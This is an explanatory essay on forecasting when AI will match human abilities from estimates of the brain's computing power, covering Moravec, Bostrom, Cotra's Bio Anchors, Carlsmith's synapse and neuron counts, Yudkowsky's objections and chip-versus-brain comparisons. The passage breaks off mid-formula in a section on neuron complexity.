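# Predicting the Capabilities of Unbuilt Minds from the Human Brain

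## What a forecast based on the brain assumes

For decades, forecasters of machine intelligence have estimated how much computing a human brain does, worked out when computers will do as much, and expected machines with roughly human abilities at about that date. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both expected cheap computers to match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a more elaborate forecast, Bio Anchors, which estimated how much computing it would take to produce such a machine as well as to run it.

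### Neurons, operations and training

A human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites bring signals in, and a long fibre called the axon carries them away. A neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane. When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to its many endings. Each ending meets another cell at a synapse, usually across a thin gap. The spike can release chemicals into the gap that raise or lower the second neuron's voltage, making it more or less likely to spike. The size of this effect varies between synapses and changes with experience, and these changes are one way a brain learns. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, puts the number of synapses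 at 10^14 to 10^15, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron.

Forecasters count a computer's work in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a computer does per second. In 2020 a V100, a processor common in AI work, cost about $10,000 and did up to 10^14 FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku cost about $1 billion and did 4×10^17, between three and four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. A brain estimate is the number of FLOP/s that would be enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software.

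Most current AI systems learn their skills from examples or practice, so they need computing power both for training and for running. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the system, and running compute is what the finished system uses while it works. Training can take far more. ResNet-152, a program that classifies images, uses about 10^10 FLOP on one picture, while its training took about 10^19, a billion times as much, according to Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). AlphaGo Zero, which the company DeepMind built to play the board game Go, played almost five million games against itself in training. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, already expected robot makers to take advantage of this difference by doing the learning on big computers at the factory and copying the result into any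 number of robots with modest processors. A brain estimate is a figure for running compute and leaves out the computation needed to produce the software.

### The basic argument

The simplest version of the argument is that the brain does about N operations per second and computers will reach that speed in year Y, so machines will match people in about year Y.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, worked the numbers in a way that is easy to follow. If C is the speed of the best computer today and T is the time that speed takes to double, then

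wait until Y = T × log2(N / C)

Bostrom set C to 1.5×10^12 operations per second, the speed of the fastest supercomputer in December 1997. He set T to 12 or 18 months, based on Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at a fairly steady pace. N was harder to estimate, and he used two values. The higher one is based on 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at every synapse, and 5 bits in each signal. The product is 2.5×10^17, which Bostrom gives as 10^17. The lower one, 10^14, came from Moravec, who had scaled up an estimate for the retina.

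The lower value is six doublings above the 1997 machine, and Bostrom predicted that computers would reach it between 2004 and 2008. The higher value is sixteen doublings above the same machine. He predicted that computers would reach it in about 2015 at the faster doubling time and 2024 at the slower, a year or two later than the doublings alone imply.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the fact that the predicted date depends on the logarithm of the brain's estimated computing power. If that estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date is off by only ten doublings of computing power, or ten to fifteen years, and a forecast accurate to within fifteen years would still be useful.

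Bostrom's hardware forecast was good. By 2020, Fugaku had passed even the higher value. But nobody in 2020 had a program for any machine that could do most of what people can do. Bostrom's forecast covered only when the hardware would arrive. He wrote that superintelligence also needs software, and he gave separate reasons for expecting that software within the first third of the century.

### Six assumptions

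For the basic argument to go through, six things have to be true.

1. "Matching the brain" has a definite meaning. Carlsmith chooses performance on cognitive tasks, such as reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing, within a week, a review as good as an average referee's. A working copy of one particular person's mind is a different target and could require much finer detail. If forecasters leave the meaning open, they can agree on every number and still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

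2. Operations are the right unit. The brain need not be doing anything that resembles a FLOP, as Carlsmith points out, so any brain estimate is a translation. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, considers counting basic operations as a way to measure the cognitive work of future AI systems, and notes that this takes some sense of what the different numbers mean. Computers also need memory. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, did not have the 10,000 terabytes it would have taken to store the strengths of all the synapses, and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. If operations are the wrong unit, a computer can reach N FLOP/s and still lack the memory, or the speed in moving data, to do the job.

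3. Someone can estimate N. Published figures run from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, partly because their authors model the brain at very different levels of detail. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) settles on 10^16 as a central value while granting that the question "has no canonical answer". Much smaller nervous systems are hard enough. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. If nobody can narrow the range for the human brain, the date is useless, since sixteen orders of magnitude amount to 53 doublings, or 80 years at 18 months each.

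4. The brain is neither far better nor far worse than the best possible design. Evolution had to build it from slow parts, on a small energy budget, with no chance to start again. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, is confident that a mind at least as capable could run on fewer operations. Some people expect the reverse, that biology is so intricate and efficient that digital hardware will reproduce its work only at great expense. If the brain is a poor design then capable machines can arrive well before Y, and if it is better than anything engineers can manage, computers with N FLOP/s will fall short of it.

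5. Enough hardware brings the software with it. "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power," Moravec wrote. Training lends this some support, because it turns computing and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. But then the quantity to forecast is training compute, and N is a figure for running compute. If the assumption is false, computers as powerful as a brain can stand about for years with nothing suitable to run.

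6. Forecasters know the trends in hardware and software. Cotra tracked effective compute, which is the computing used multiplied by the gain from better methods, and expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports, mainly because methods improved much faster than she had supposed. If the trends are wrong the date is wrong, however good the work on the brain: a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years to close at Cotra's rate and about 12 at the observed one.

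These errors affect the forecast by different amounts. An error about the brain changes N, which is inside the logarithm, so a factor of ten shifts the forecast by three or four doublings. An error about the trend changes T, which multiplies the whole wait, so it matters more the further off the date is. The formula has no term for the difficulty of writing the software.

Yudkowsky builds his case on that omission. He argues that the date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing they would need at any given level of knowledge. He saw a good graph for the first but none for the other two, and he thought that ignorance of either was enough to invalidate the forecast. He was too pessimistic about measuring the computing that knowledge saves. Researchers have since measured how quickly better methods reduce the computing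 needed for a fixed result, and Astral Codex Ten judges that progress from 2020 to early 2026 fitted Cotra's picture of methods as a multiplier on computing, with no new paradigm disrupting it. Her graph of that improvement had the right form but the wrong slope. She was still guessing how much computing a machine with general human ability would need, at today's level of knowledge or any other, and she based most of her guesses on the brain.

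### A sample of one

Forecasts still rely on the brain because it is the only undisputed example of general intelligence at human level. It shows that such intelligence is possible, and that a little over a kilogram of tissue running on about 20 watts is enough for it. Moravec compared the brain to birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

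The human brain shows that a mind like ours is possible, and a good estimate of the brain's computing power also gives an amount that would be enough for one. The minimum is somewhere below that, perhaps far below. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of someone who wants to build a bridge over a river with a pile of bricks and knows of only one other bridge like it. If that bridge is brick, counting its bricks gives a number that is certainly enough, but not the smallest number a cleverer builder could use. If it is steel, the builder first has to work out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel. Someone converting synapses into FLOP/s is in roughly that position.

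The brain's existence is also weaker evidence than it looks about how hard intelligence is to produce, because of a selection effect described by Shulman and Bostrom (2012) in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask the question. If intelligence at our level evolved on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, exactly as they would if it happened nearly everywhere. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this objection can be wholly or partly answered, depending on disputed principles for reasoning about observers, and that the record of evolution on Earth rules out many particular ways in which intelligence might have been exceedingly hard to reach. But a forecaster cannot take the fact that blind evolution produced intelligence once and conclude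 from that alone that it is not very difficult, or that competent engineers should manage it before long. The hope that software will follow hardware often depends on that inference.

Yudkowsky objects to comparing resources at all. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI was due as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. People reject that comparison because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that brains and chips use computation just as differently, and that comparing their operations sounds more plausible only because people know less about how each uses computation. This is a strong objection to predicting a date from the comparison. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that some number of FLOP/s would be enough, since that claim allows the machine to work in a completely different way and to need far less.

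### Dates as probabilities

Because so much is uncertain, careful forecasters give a probability distribution over dates rather than a single year. They divide 100% of their confidence among the possible years and usually reserve some for the far future or never. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event has happened. Someone who gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2090 has a median of 2040. The most likely single year, the mode, can be much earlier, say 2034, because the remaining probability is spread thinly over many later decades. Distributions also work for other quantities, and Carlsmith uses one for the brain estimate itself, giving better than even odds that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough and less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21.

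Several newspapers confused these figures when they covered the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025 and new forecasts some months later. The newspapers reported a large delay. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, explains that reporters had compared the group's old most likely year with newer figures of a different kind, some of them medians. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, had moved his median for artificial general intelligence from 2028 to the end of 2030. His colleague Eli Lifland, who uses the same model with different inputs, had a median of January 2035. The group also warns that running a model on the median value of every input may not produce the median of the model's results, and that the two sometimes differ significantly.

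Widening a probability distribution does not correct a misplaced median. In Yudkowsky's essay, written as a dialogue, one character proposes that anyone unsure about Moravec's reasoning should spread their probability widely but keep the median at Moravec's year. Yudkowsky answers that the first such machine might need more or less computing than a brain, and that nothing makes the two equally likely. He is right that the median needs its own argument. A forecaster who thinks the brain is inefficient has a reason to move the median earlier, and one who expects the software to lag has a reason to move it later.

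## Deciding what to compare and in which unit

An estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain could mean that a computer this fast could do what people do, that no slower computer could, or that the brain itself computes at about this speed. Most of the evidence is about the first claim, how much computing power would be enough. A forecaster also has to decide whether FLOP/s is the right unit, because a chip can far exceed the brain in arithmetic and still be far behind it in memory.

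### Enough, and the least that would be enough

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s (F) would be enough for a machine to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. He judges the machine only by its inputs and outputs, so it would not need to be conscious. F does not have to be enough for one machine to match the best human performance in every field. If a task also requires a body, F covers only the brain's part.

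His bridge builder can answer that kind of question by counting the bricks in the old bridge. To find the fewest bricks that would be enough, he would need a theory of how efficient bridges can be, because more careful counting wouldn't give him that number.

For some tasks, the brain can perform far more operations than a computer would need. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky mentions adding 16,986 and 11,398 in one's head. If that takes a person five seconds, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s could perform 5×10^15 operations in that time, while a computer needs one operation to add the numbers.

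Addition is an unfair example because F has to cover every task, so the most demanding tasks set the minimum. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that he expects the brain to use most of its resources to do at least some things nearly as efficiently as possible. Carlsmith did not look into this, but if Christiano is right, the minimum for the full range of human tasks can't be far below the brain's own figure.

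Yudkowsky thinks the minimum is lower, and one of his reasons is that neurons are slow. A typical neuron can spike at most about 200 times a second, so a brain recognises a face in about 100 consecutive steps or fewer, with a huge number of neurons working in parallel. A processor can imitate 1,000 neurons that each do one operation at the same moment by doing 1,000 operations in sequence. But neurons working in parallel often can't imitate a sequence of operations, because a step may need the result of the step before it. Some tasks should therefore require a vast number of parallel operations in a brain but very few operations on a chip. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how much of human thinking consists of such tasks. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, takes Yudkowsky to expect software well over 100 times as efficient as the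 brain's. Karnofsky would not bet on that for AI developed in the coming decades, even if it is possible in principle.

Whoever is right about the minimum, an estimate based on the brain shows how much computation is enough, not how much is required. The brain is a working design, so once someone has translated it into FLOP/s, it shows that F is enough. Showing that F is required would mean ruling out every design that needs fewer FLOP/s, including those nobody has thought of. So when computers pass a sound estimate of F, a shortage of FLOP/s can no longer explain the lack of machines with human abilities. Such machines might be possible before then, so it is a mistake to treat the year when computers reach F as the earliest possible date.

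### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Carlsmith thinks "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" has no definite value until somebody says what the number is for, just as there is no answer to how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge until somebody gives the purpose of the comparison. He began his research supposing that there might be a standard meaning he hadn't come across, but he ended up sorting the candidate definitions into four groups and was not satisfied with any of them. One of his tests, which he got from Christiano, is to try a definition on an ordinary computer. A V100 does 10^14 FLOP/s, so a good definition should give that number for a V100.

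The simplest meaning is the smallest number of FLOP/s that could do the brain's tasks by any method. This is the minimum again. Brains and existing AI systems provide only indirect evidence about it, and it is of limited use in forecasting. Knowing that superintelligent aliens could get human abilities out of today's computers would not tell us when human engineers will do so.

Another approach is to count only methods that resemble the brain's. This makes neuroscience much more relevant, but somebody has to choose how close the resemblance must be, and each choice gives a different number. A program might copy only the division of labour between the brain's two hemispheres and do everything else in an efficient way quite unlike the brain's, or it might copy every channel in every membrane. The same problem arises with machines that engineers understand completely. Carlsmith imagines someone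 playing the video game Donkey Kong on a MOS 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, and asks how many FLOP/s it would take to play it "the way the MOS 6502 does it". The answer depends on whether the copy has to reproduce the transistors, the logic gates they form, or only the overall architecture. If it has to reproduce the transistors, the definition fails the V100 test, because simulating all of a V100's transistors would take far more than 10^14 FLOP/s.

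Nick Beckstead suggested to Carlsmith that every state of the program should correspond to a state of the brain, with the same transitions between states. Carlsmith thinks something like this might work. Someone would still have to specify how exact the correspondence must be and which operations count as basic.

A definition can also be limited to systems that some process would find, such as a rerun of evolution or a particular kind of training. Of these definitions, Carlsmith prefers the number of FLOP/s that the first human-built systems with these abilities will use, because it bears directly on when such systems will be built. But estimating that number requires predicting which kinds of training produce which abilities, which is most of the forecasting problem.

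The remaining definitions measure the brain by how many operations it does per second, as a specification sheet would for a computer. But a brain opens far more ion channels per second than it sends spikes through synapses, and it is not obvious why either should count as the operation. "You can't just pick a thing to count, and count it," Carlsmith writes. The definition he finds most promising is the number of FLOP/s that would cover any task an arbitrarily skilled programmer could get the brain to do. This definition works for a V100, since no programmer can get more than 10^14 FLOP/s out of it. Applying it to a brain requires deciding which changes count as programming and which as rebuilding. Teaching a person to read is programming, if anything is, but resetting their synapses one by one might amount to making a different brain.

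The term "brain-equivalent" is harmless when it serves only as a unit of computing speed, much as horsepower is a unit of power. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* adds up the world's computing in brain-equivalents of 10^16 FLOP/s each. It calls this a reference unit and doesn't claim that 10^16 FLOP/s would reproduce a human mind. It doesn't follow that a data centre with a million brain-equivalents could do the thinking of a million people.

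### One chip and one brain, in five units

Carlsmith chose FLOP/s mainly because Cotra's forecast needed them, and he calls the choice a key limitation. His estimates assume that the computer has enough memory, and can move data fast enough, to keep its arithmetic units busy. A real computer rated at 10^15 FLOP/s may meet neither condition.

A chip's memory capacity is the number of bytes it can hold close to its arithmetic units, and its memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second it can move between that memory and those units. In the comparison below, communication means traffic between chips. The usual candidate for the brain's memory is the strengths of its synapses. Memory bandwidth has no exact counterpart in the brain, because a synapse stores its strength where it uses it, but the closest is the traffic among neighbouring neurons. Long axons correspond to the links between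 chips.

Nvidia's Rubin, an AI processor launched in January 2026, is a convenient example. Tom's Hardware gives its arithmetic speed, memory and memory bandwidth, and Hashrate Index gives the speed of its link to other chips. The table's power draw of 2,000 watts is a round figure. The brain's memory figure is based on one byte per synapse. The brain's bandwidth and communication figures are rough estimates by Christiano, who assumed about 10 bits per spike. Carlsmith reports these estimates but did not check them.

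| Unit | Rubin | Human brain | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5×10^16 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s (probably enough, according to Carlsmith) | Chip, 50 times |
| Memory | 2.9×10^11 bytes | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes | Brain, 350 to 3,500 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.2×10^13 bytes/s | 10^11 bytes/s among nearby neurons | Chip, 220 times |
| Communication | 3.6×10^12 bytes/s | 10^9 bytes/s across the brain | Chip, 3,600 times |
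| Power | 2,000 W | 20 W | Brain, 100 times less |

The chip's lead in arithmetic depends on the brain estimate. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^16, which cuts the lead to five times. Liang (2025), in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, uses 10^18, which puts the brain 20 times ahead. The chip's figure also depends on precision, because Nvidia quotes it for 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values. According to Liang, a single GPU (the kind of processor that does most AI work) became about 1,000 times faster at 16-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2025, and up to 10,000 times faster with 4-bit arithmetic, so up to a factor of ten in that progress comes from using cruder numbers. The low precision may not matter much here, since a study that Carlsmith cites found at least 4.7 bits of information in a synapse, or about 26 distinguishable strengths, which is also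 fairly crude.

A brain's worth of computer is much larger when measured by memory than by arithmetic, which gives only a fiftieth of one chip. Storing one byte per synapse would take 350 to 3,500 Rubins, or between 5 and 48 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Together those chips would do at least 1.7×10^19 FLOP/s, which is 17,000 times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough.

Bandwidth limits how much of a chip's arithmetic a program can use. A Rubin chip can do about 2,300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. When it runs a language model for a single user, it has to fetch, roughly speaking, every parameter the model uses (the numbers that training adjusted) for each word, and it does about two operations with each parameter. At 4 bits per parameter, that makes four operations per byte, so the chip manages about 9×10^13 FLOP/s. This is less than 0.2% of its rating and less than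 a tenth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

Companies get around this by batching, in which the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for many users' conversations at the same time. A brain thinks for only one person, so it cannot batch. A chip's rating is therefore a fair guide to how much thinking it could do in bulk, but a poor one to how fast it could run a single mind. The problem has been getting worse because memory bandwidth has grown far more slowly than arithmetic speed, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Fetching a byte from separate memory chips also takes about 100 times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the processor itself.

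Engineers can trade these quantities against one another. The Groq 3, a chip that Nvidia sells alongside the Rubin, keeps its data on the processor. Hashrate Index gives its bandwidth as about 80 terabytes per second, nearly four times the Rubin's, but the Groq 3 holds only about 500 megabytes, less than a five-hundredth of what the Rubin holds. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) compares accelerators at equal FLOP/s and finds that a Groq design needs about nine times the chip area of Nvidia's H100. If two chips for the same market can differ this much, the brain may well have a different balance from either. That is a problem for estimates that infer the brain's FLOP/s from its measured communication, using the ratio found in computers.

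The choice of unit can move a forecast by decades. Between the V100 of 2017 and the Rubin of 2026, the rated arithmetic speed of a single chip grew 500-fold, partly because the newer rating uses lower-precision numbers. Memory bandwidth grew 22-fold and memory only about tenfold. If memory keeps growing at that pace, a single chip will hold 10^14 bytes in about 2050 and 10^15 in the late 2050s, whereas a single chip reached 10^15 FLOP/s in the early 2020s. A machine with enough chips can already hold that much memory, so a forecaster also has to say how large a machine the comparison allows.

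Power is the brain's best-known advantage, but the size of that advantage per operation is very uncertain. Liang divides 10^18 operations per second by 25 watts and gets 4×10^16 per watt, about 1,600 times the Rubin's 2.5×10^13. *More than MACs* (2025) counts one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse and gets between 3.5×10^12 and 3.5×10^13 per watt. The Rubin falls within that range, and most of the 170 accelerators in a survey the paper cites fall below it. The two brain calculations use almost the same wattage, so nearly all of the thousandfold disagreement comes from the estimate of the brain's operations, and energy efficiency cannot be used as an independent check on that estimate. *More than MACs* also warns that its comparison leaves out the high cost of artificial memory, the dependence on batching and the limited ability of artificial systems to learn.

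### The 20-watt objection

If Yudkowsky's 20-watt objection holds, every comparison in the table above is useless for forecasting. He argues that if similar use of computation were a good reason to expect similar ability, similar use of energy would be an equally good one, and we would have to conclude, absurdly, that a machine using as much energy as the brain should be about as capable. He thinks that not knowing how brains and future machines use computation doesn't justify the comparison either, because "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock".

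The energy comparison looks even less sensible for larger machines. By Liang's figures, the top-ranked supercomputer draws 29.58 megawatts, as much as 1.2 million brains at 25 watts each, but this doesn't mean it could replace 1.2 million people.

There are good reasons to think that computation is more closely connected to ability than energy is, and if so, the objection fails. Moving a program to a newer chip can cut its energy use to a hundredth without changing its answers, but a program allowed only a hundredth of the operations it needs never finishes. In a computer, energy affects ability only through the operations it makes possible, so if we already know how many operations a program gets and how good the program is, knowing its energy use doesn't help us predict its answers.

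A computer could in principle imitate the relevant steps in a brain one by one, and we can estimate how many FLOP/s this would take. The brain is therefore evidence about how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer. Watts can't be translated in the same way. A brain runs on 20 watts, but we can't work out from this how many watts would be enough for a chip without knowing how many operations the chip gets from each watt.

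Experience with AI systems also supports comparing computing rather than watts. Liang describes the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, under which a language model's performance improves predictably as developers increase the number of parameters, the training data and the computing. Developers acted on this, and the computing used for training rose from about 10^18 FLOP for AlexNet, an image classifier, in 2012 to nearly 10^26 for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Extra computing also helps a finished model, which can do better on hard problems by working through them step by step, using hundreds of times as much computing as an immediate answer. A similar law for watts could not hold from one generation of chips to the next, because the number of operations per watt keeps changing.

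In 2021, Yudkowsky suspected that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to human size and trained with the methods of the day, would level off not very far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something not too different from that architecture, with enough computing power and decades of further innovation, was a strong contender for transformative AI. Nobody has run the exact experiment, because developers changed both the architecture and the training. But descendants of those models have used far more computing power and are far more capable than GPT-4, so Karnofsky's expectation looks better so far.

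The scaling results show that more computing makes a given kind of system better at predicting text, but not how much computing that kind of system needs to match a person. They don't place the brain on the same curve either. To predict ability from watts, a forecaster needs to know both operations per watt and ability per operation. A forecaster who starts from operations needs only the second, which is an advantage, but the second is very unstable. According to Liang, operations per watt at 16-bit precision rose about 100-fold between 2012 and 2025, or about 1.4-fold a year. Methods have lately improved faster than that, judging by the growth of effective compute since 2020. Yudkowsky is therefore right to distrust anyone who expects a machine to get about as much ability out of each operation as a brain does.

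In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method but still finds it useful for setting a bound. He argues that by the time people can afford one route to transformative AI, somebody will plausibly have taken it or found a cheaper one. Yudkowsky replies that this works only if that route would actually produce transformative AI. His objection is weak against a bound on the compute needed to run such a system, because the brain is a working design. It is much stronger against a bound on training compute, because a working brain does not show that any particular training method would produce its equal.

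## Estimating the brain's computing from its neurons and synapses

The most common way to estimate the brain's computing is to count its parts and multiply by the computing needed to imitate each one. Carlsmith built most of his 2020 report around this method. He is a philosopher by training, so he consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. He also compared the result with estimates based on artificial vision, physical limits and communication between neurons. He warns that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards low estimates.

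A neuron contains a vast amount of chemical machinery, so anyone estimating the brain's computing from its parts has to decide what to leave out. Carlsmith's rule is that a process inside a cell affects what a person can do only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A program that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones can therefore ignore everything else. He then adds up the computing needed for ordinary signalling by spikes, for learning, and for all other kinds of signal.

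### Counting spikes at synapses

For ordinary signalling, the calculation takes two lines:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second

10^13 to 10^15 events per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per event = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

A synaptic event here is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. The estimate spans four orders of magnitude because the values used for the number of synapses and the firing rate each span a factor of ten, and those for the computing required for each event span a factor of a hundred.

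Researchers have counted neurons more reliably than the brain's other parts. The best count is 86 billion, plus or minus 8 billion, which Carlsmith rounds to 10^11. Estimates of the number of synapses differ by a factor of ten, partly because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

The firing rate is partly measured and partly inferred. Some neurons can spike more than 100 times a second, and Bostrom's 1998 estimate used 100 as the average. Recordings from living brains mostly give rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second. Even these may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them.

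The brain's energy supply provides a separate check on the average firing rate. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or 0.94 if every assumption errs towards spikes using less energy. At 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Carlsmith gives this argument the most weight, so his range for the firing rate stops at 1 spike per second. If Lennie is wrong and the true average is 10, the top of the range for the brain's computing rises to 10^18 FLOP/s.

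The amount of computing to allow for each event is a judgement. The low figure, 1 FLOP, assumes that for each spike the program only adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. The high figure starts from Rahul Sarpeshkar's allowance of 40 FLOP for the way a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, which Carlsmith rounds up to 100 to allow for complications. One complication is that synapses are unreliable. A spike has less than a 10% chance of releasing any chemical at some synapses and more than a 90% chance at others. Carlsmith thinks a program could imitate this with random numbers and little extra computing, though the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it is an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in more complicated ways.

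The choice of when to count a synapse's computation is less obvious than any of these judgements, but it matters more. Carlsmith counts it only when a spike arrives, while many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, often once a millisecond. At 1 FLOP per update, that comes to 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s before adding any detail, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times what the same simple model needs when only spikes count. Carlsmith's choice seems right for a synapse with a fixed strength, since nothing about it changes between spikes. It is less certain if something important happens between spikes, or if precise timing matters a great deal. Neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, and a program that needed such precision everywhere would have to run 100,000 steps a second.

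### Counting by neuron

A program also has to work out when each neuron spikes, which can take as much computing as the synapses do. There are 1,000 to 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons, but a program may recompute each neuron's state 1,000 times a second, while the average synapse receives at most about one spike per second.

The cost depends on the model of the neuron. These figures are Carlsmith's, or follow from his:

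| Model of one neuron | Computing per time step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 FLOP per 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 FLOP per ms | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 FLOP per 0.1 ms | about 1,000,000 | about 10^17 |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 2×10^7 FLOP per ms | 2×10^10 | 2×10^21 |
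| Detailed simulation of a neuron's branches | perhaps 10^10 FLOP per ms | 10^13 | 10^24 |

The simple unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Izhikevich's model uses two short equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns seen in real neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model follows the currents of charged atoms through the membrane, but it treats the neuron as a single compartment with no branches. Carlsmith thinks this model is already more detailed than the brain's abilities require, and his impression is that many computational neuroscientists who have a view would agree. He therefore makes it the most detailed model in his estimate, which ranges from 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

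This doesn't confirm the count by synapses. Carlsmith started from 1 FLOP per synaptic event, allowed up to a hundredfold margin, and noticed that several models of neurons need about as much computation. He calls his high and low choices "neither principled nor fully independent". He doesn't add up the separate compute requirements, which would turn 10^17 into 3×10^17, because the ends of the range are too arbitrary for a factor of three to matter.

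Evidence that simple models are good enough is encouraging but incomplete. When experimenters inject a fluctuating current into the body of a neuron in a dish, fairly simple models predict 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main type of neuron in the cortex. But this method bypasses the dendrites, which may be the hardest part of the neuron to model. Nobody can yet record all the inputs to a neuron in a living brain, and for most circuits nobody knows what task the neurons perform, so it is hard to say how accurate a prediction has to be.

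### How much one neuron can compute

Dendrites process signals as well as carrying them to the cell body, though simple models treat them only as wires. Several spikes that arrive close together on one branch can have a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and a branch can produce spikes of its own. In one set of recordings from living animals, these dendritic spikes occurred five to ten times as often as spikes in the cell body.

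Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave Carlsmith a reason to think that computation in dendrites adds little to the total. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and each nonlinear step (one whose output is not simply proportional to its input) takes 10. A neuron without branches then needs 1,010 FLOP per update. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply a nonlinear step before passing the result to the cell body, the total is 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more of these steps than inputs, so even the most branched tree increases the computation only about elevenfold. The argument is sound if the program already processes every input at every time step. If it processes inputs only when spikes arrive, as in Carlsmith's main calculation, then recomputing hundreds of branches every millisecond could increase the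 computation 100-fold or more.

In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues reported the best evidence for a much higher figure. They trained an artificial network to predict the voltage and spikes of a detailed simulation of a rodent's cortical neuron to the millisecond. The network needed seven layers of 128 units. It does about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each simulated millisecond, or 2×10^10 FLOP/s, so 10^11 such networks would need 2×10^21 FLOP/s. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let more current through when the membrane's voltage is already raised. When these receptors were removed from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

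Carlsmith finds this result suggestive but gives several reasons not to rely on it. Beniaguev's group thought a more thorough search would probably find a smaller network. They also set a demanding target, since the brain may not depend on the exact millisecond at which every spike occurs. And the network copied another simulation, which may not represent living neurons accurately.

Some of the same researchers have now compared human neurons with those of rats. Steigman (2026), in *The Secret of Human Intelligence…*, reported on their paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and announced that human neurons can do much more complex computations than those of other mammals, though the study included no mammals besides humans and rats. The preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, describes simulating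 12 human and 12 rat neurons and training a three-layer network of fixed size to imitate each one. The worse the imitation, the more complex they judged the neuron to be.

They scored each imitation by its AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to one without. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then converted it into a complexity index:

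index = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

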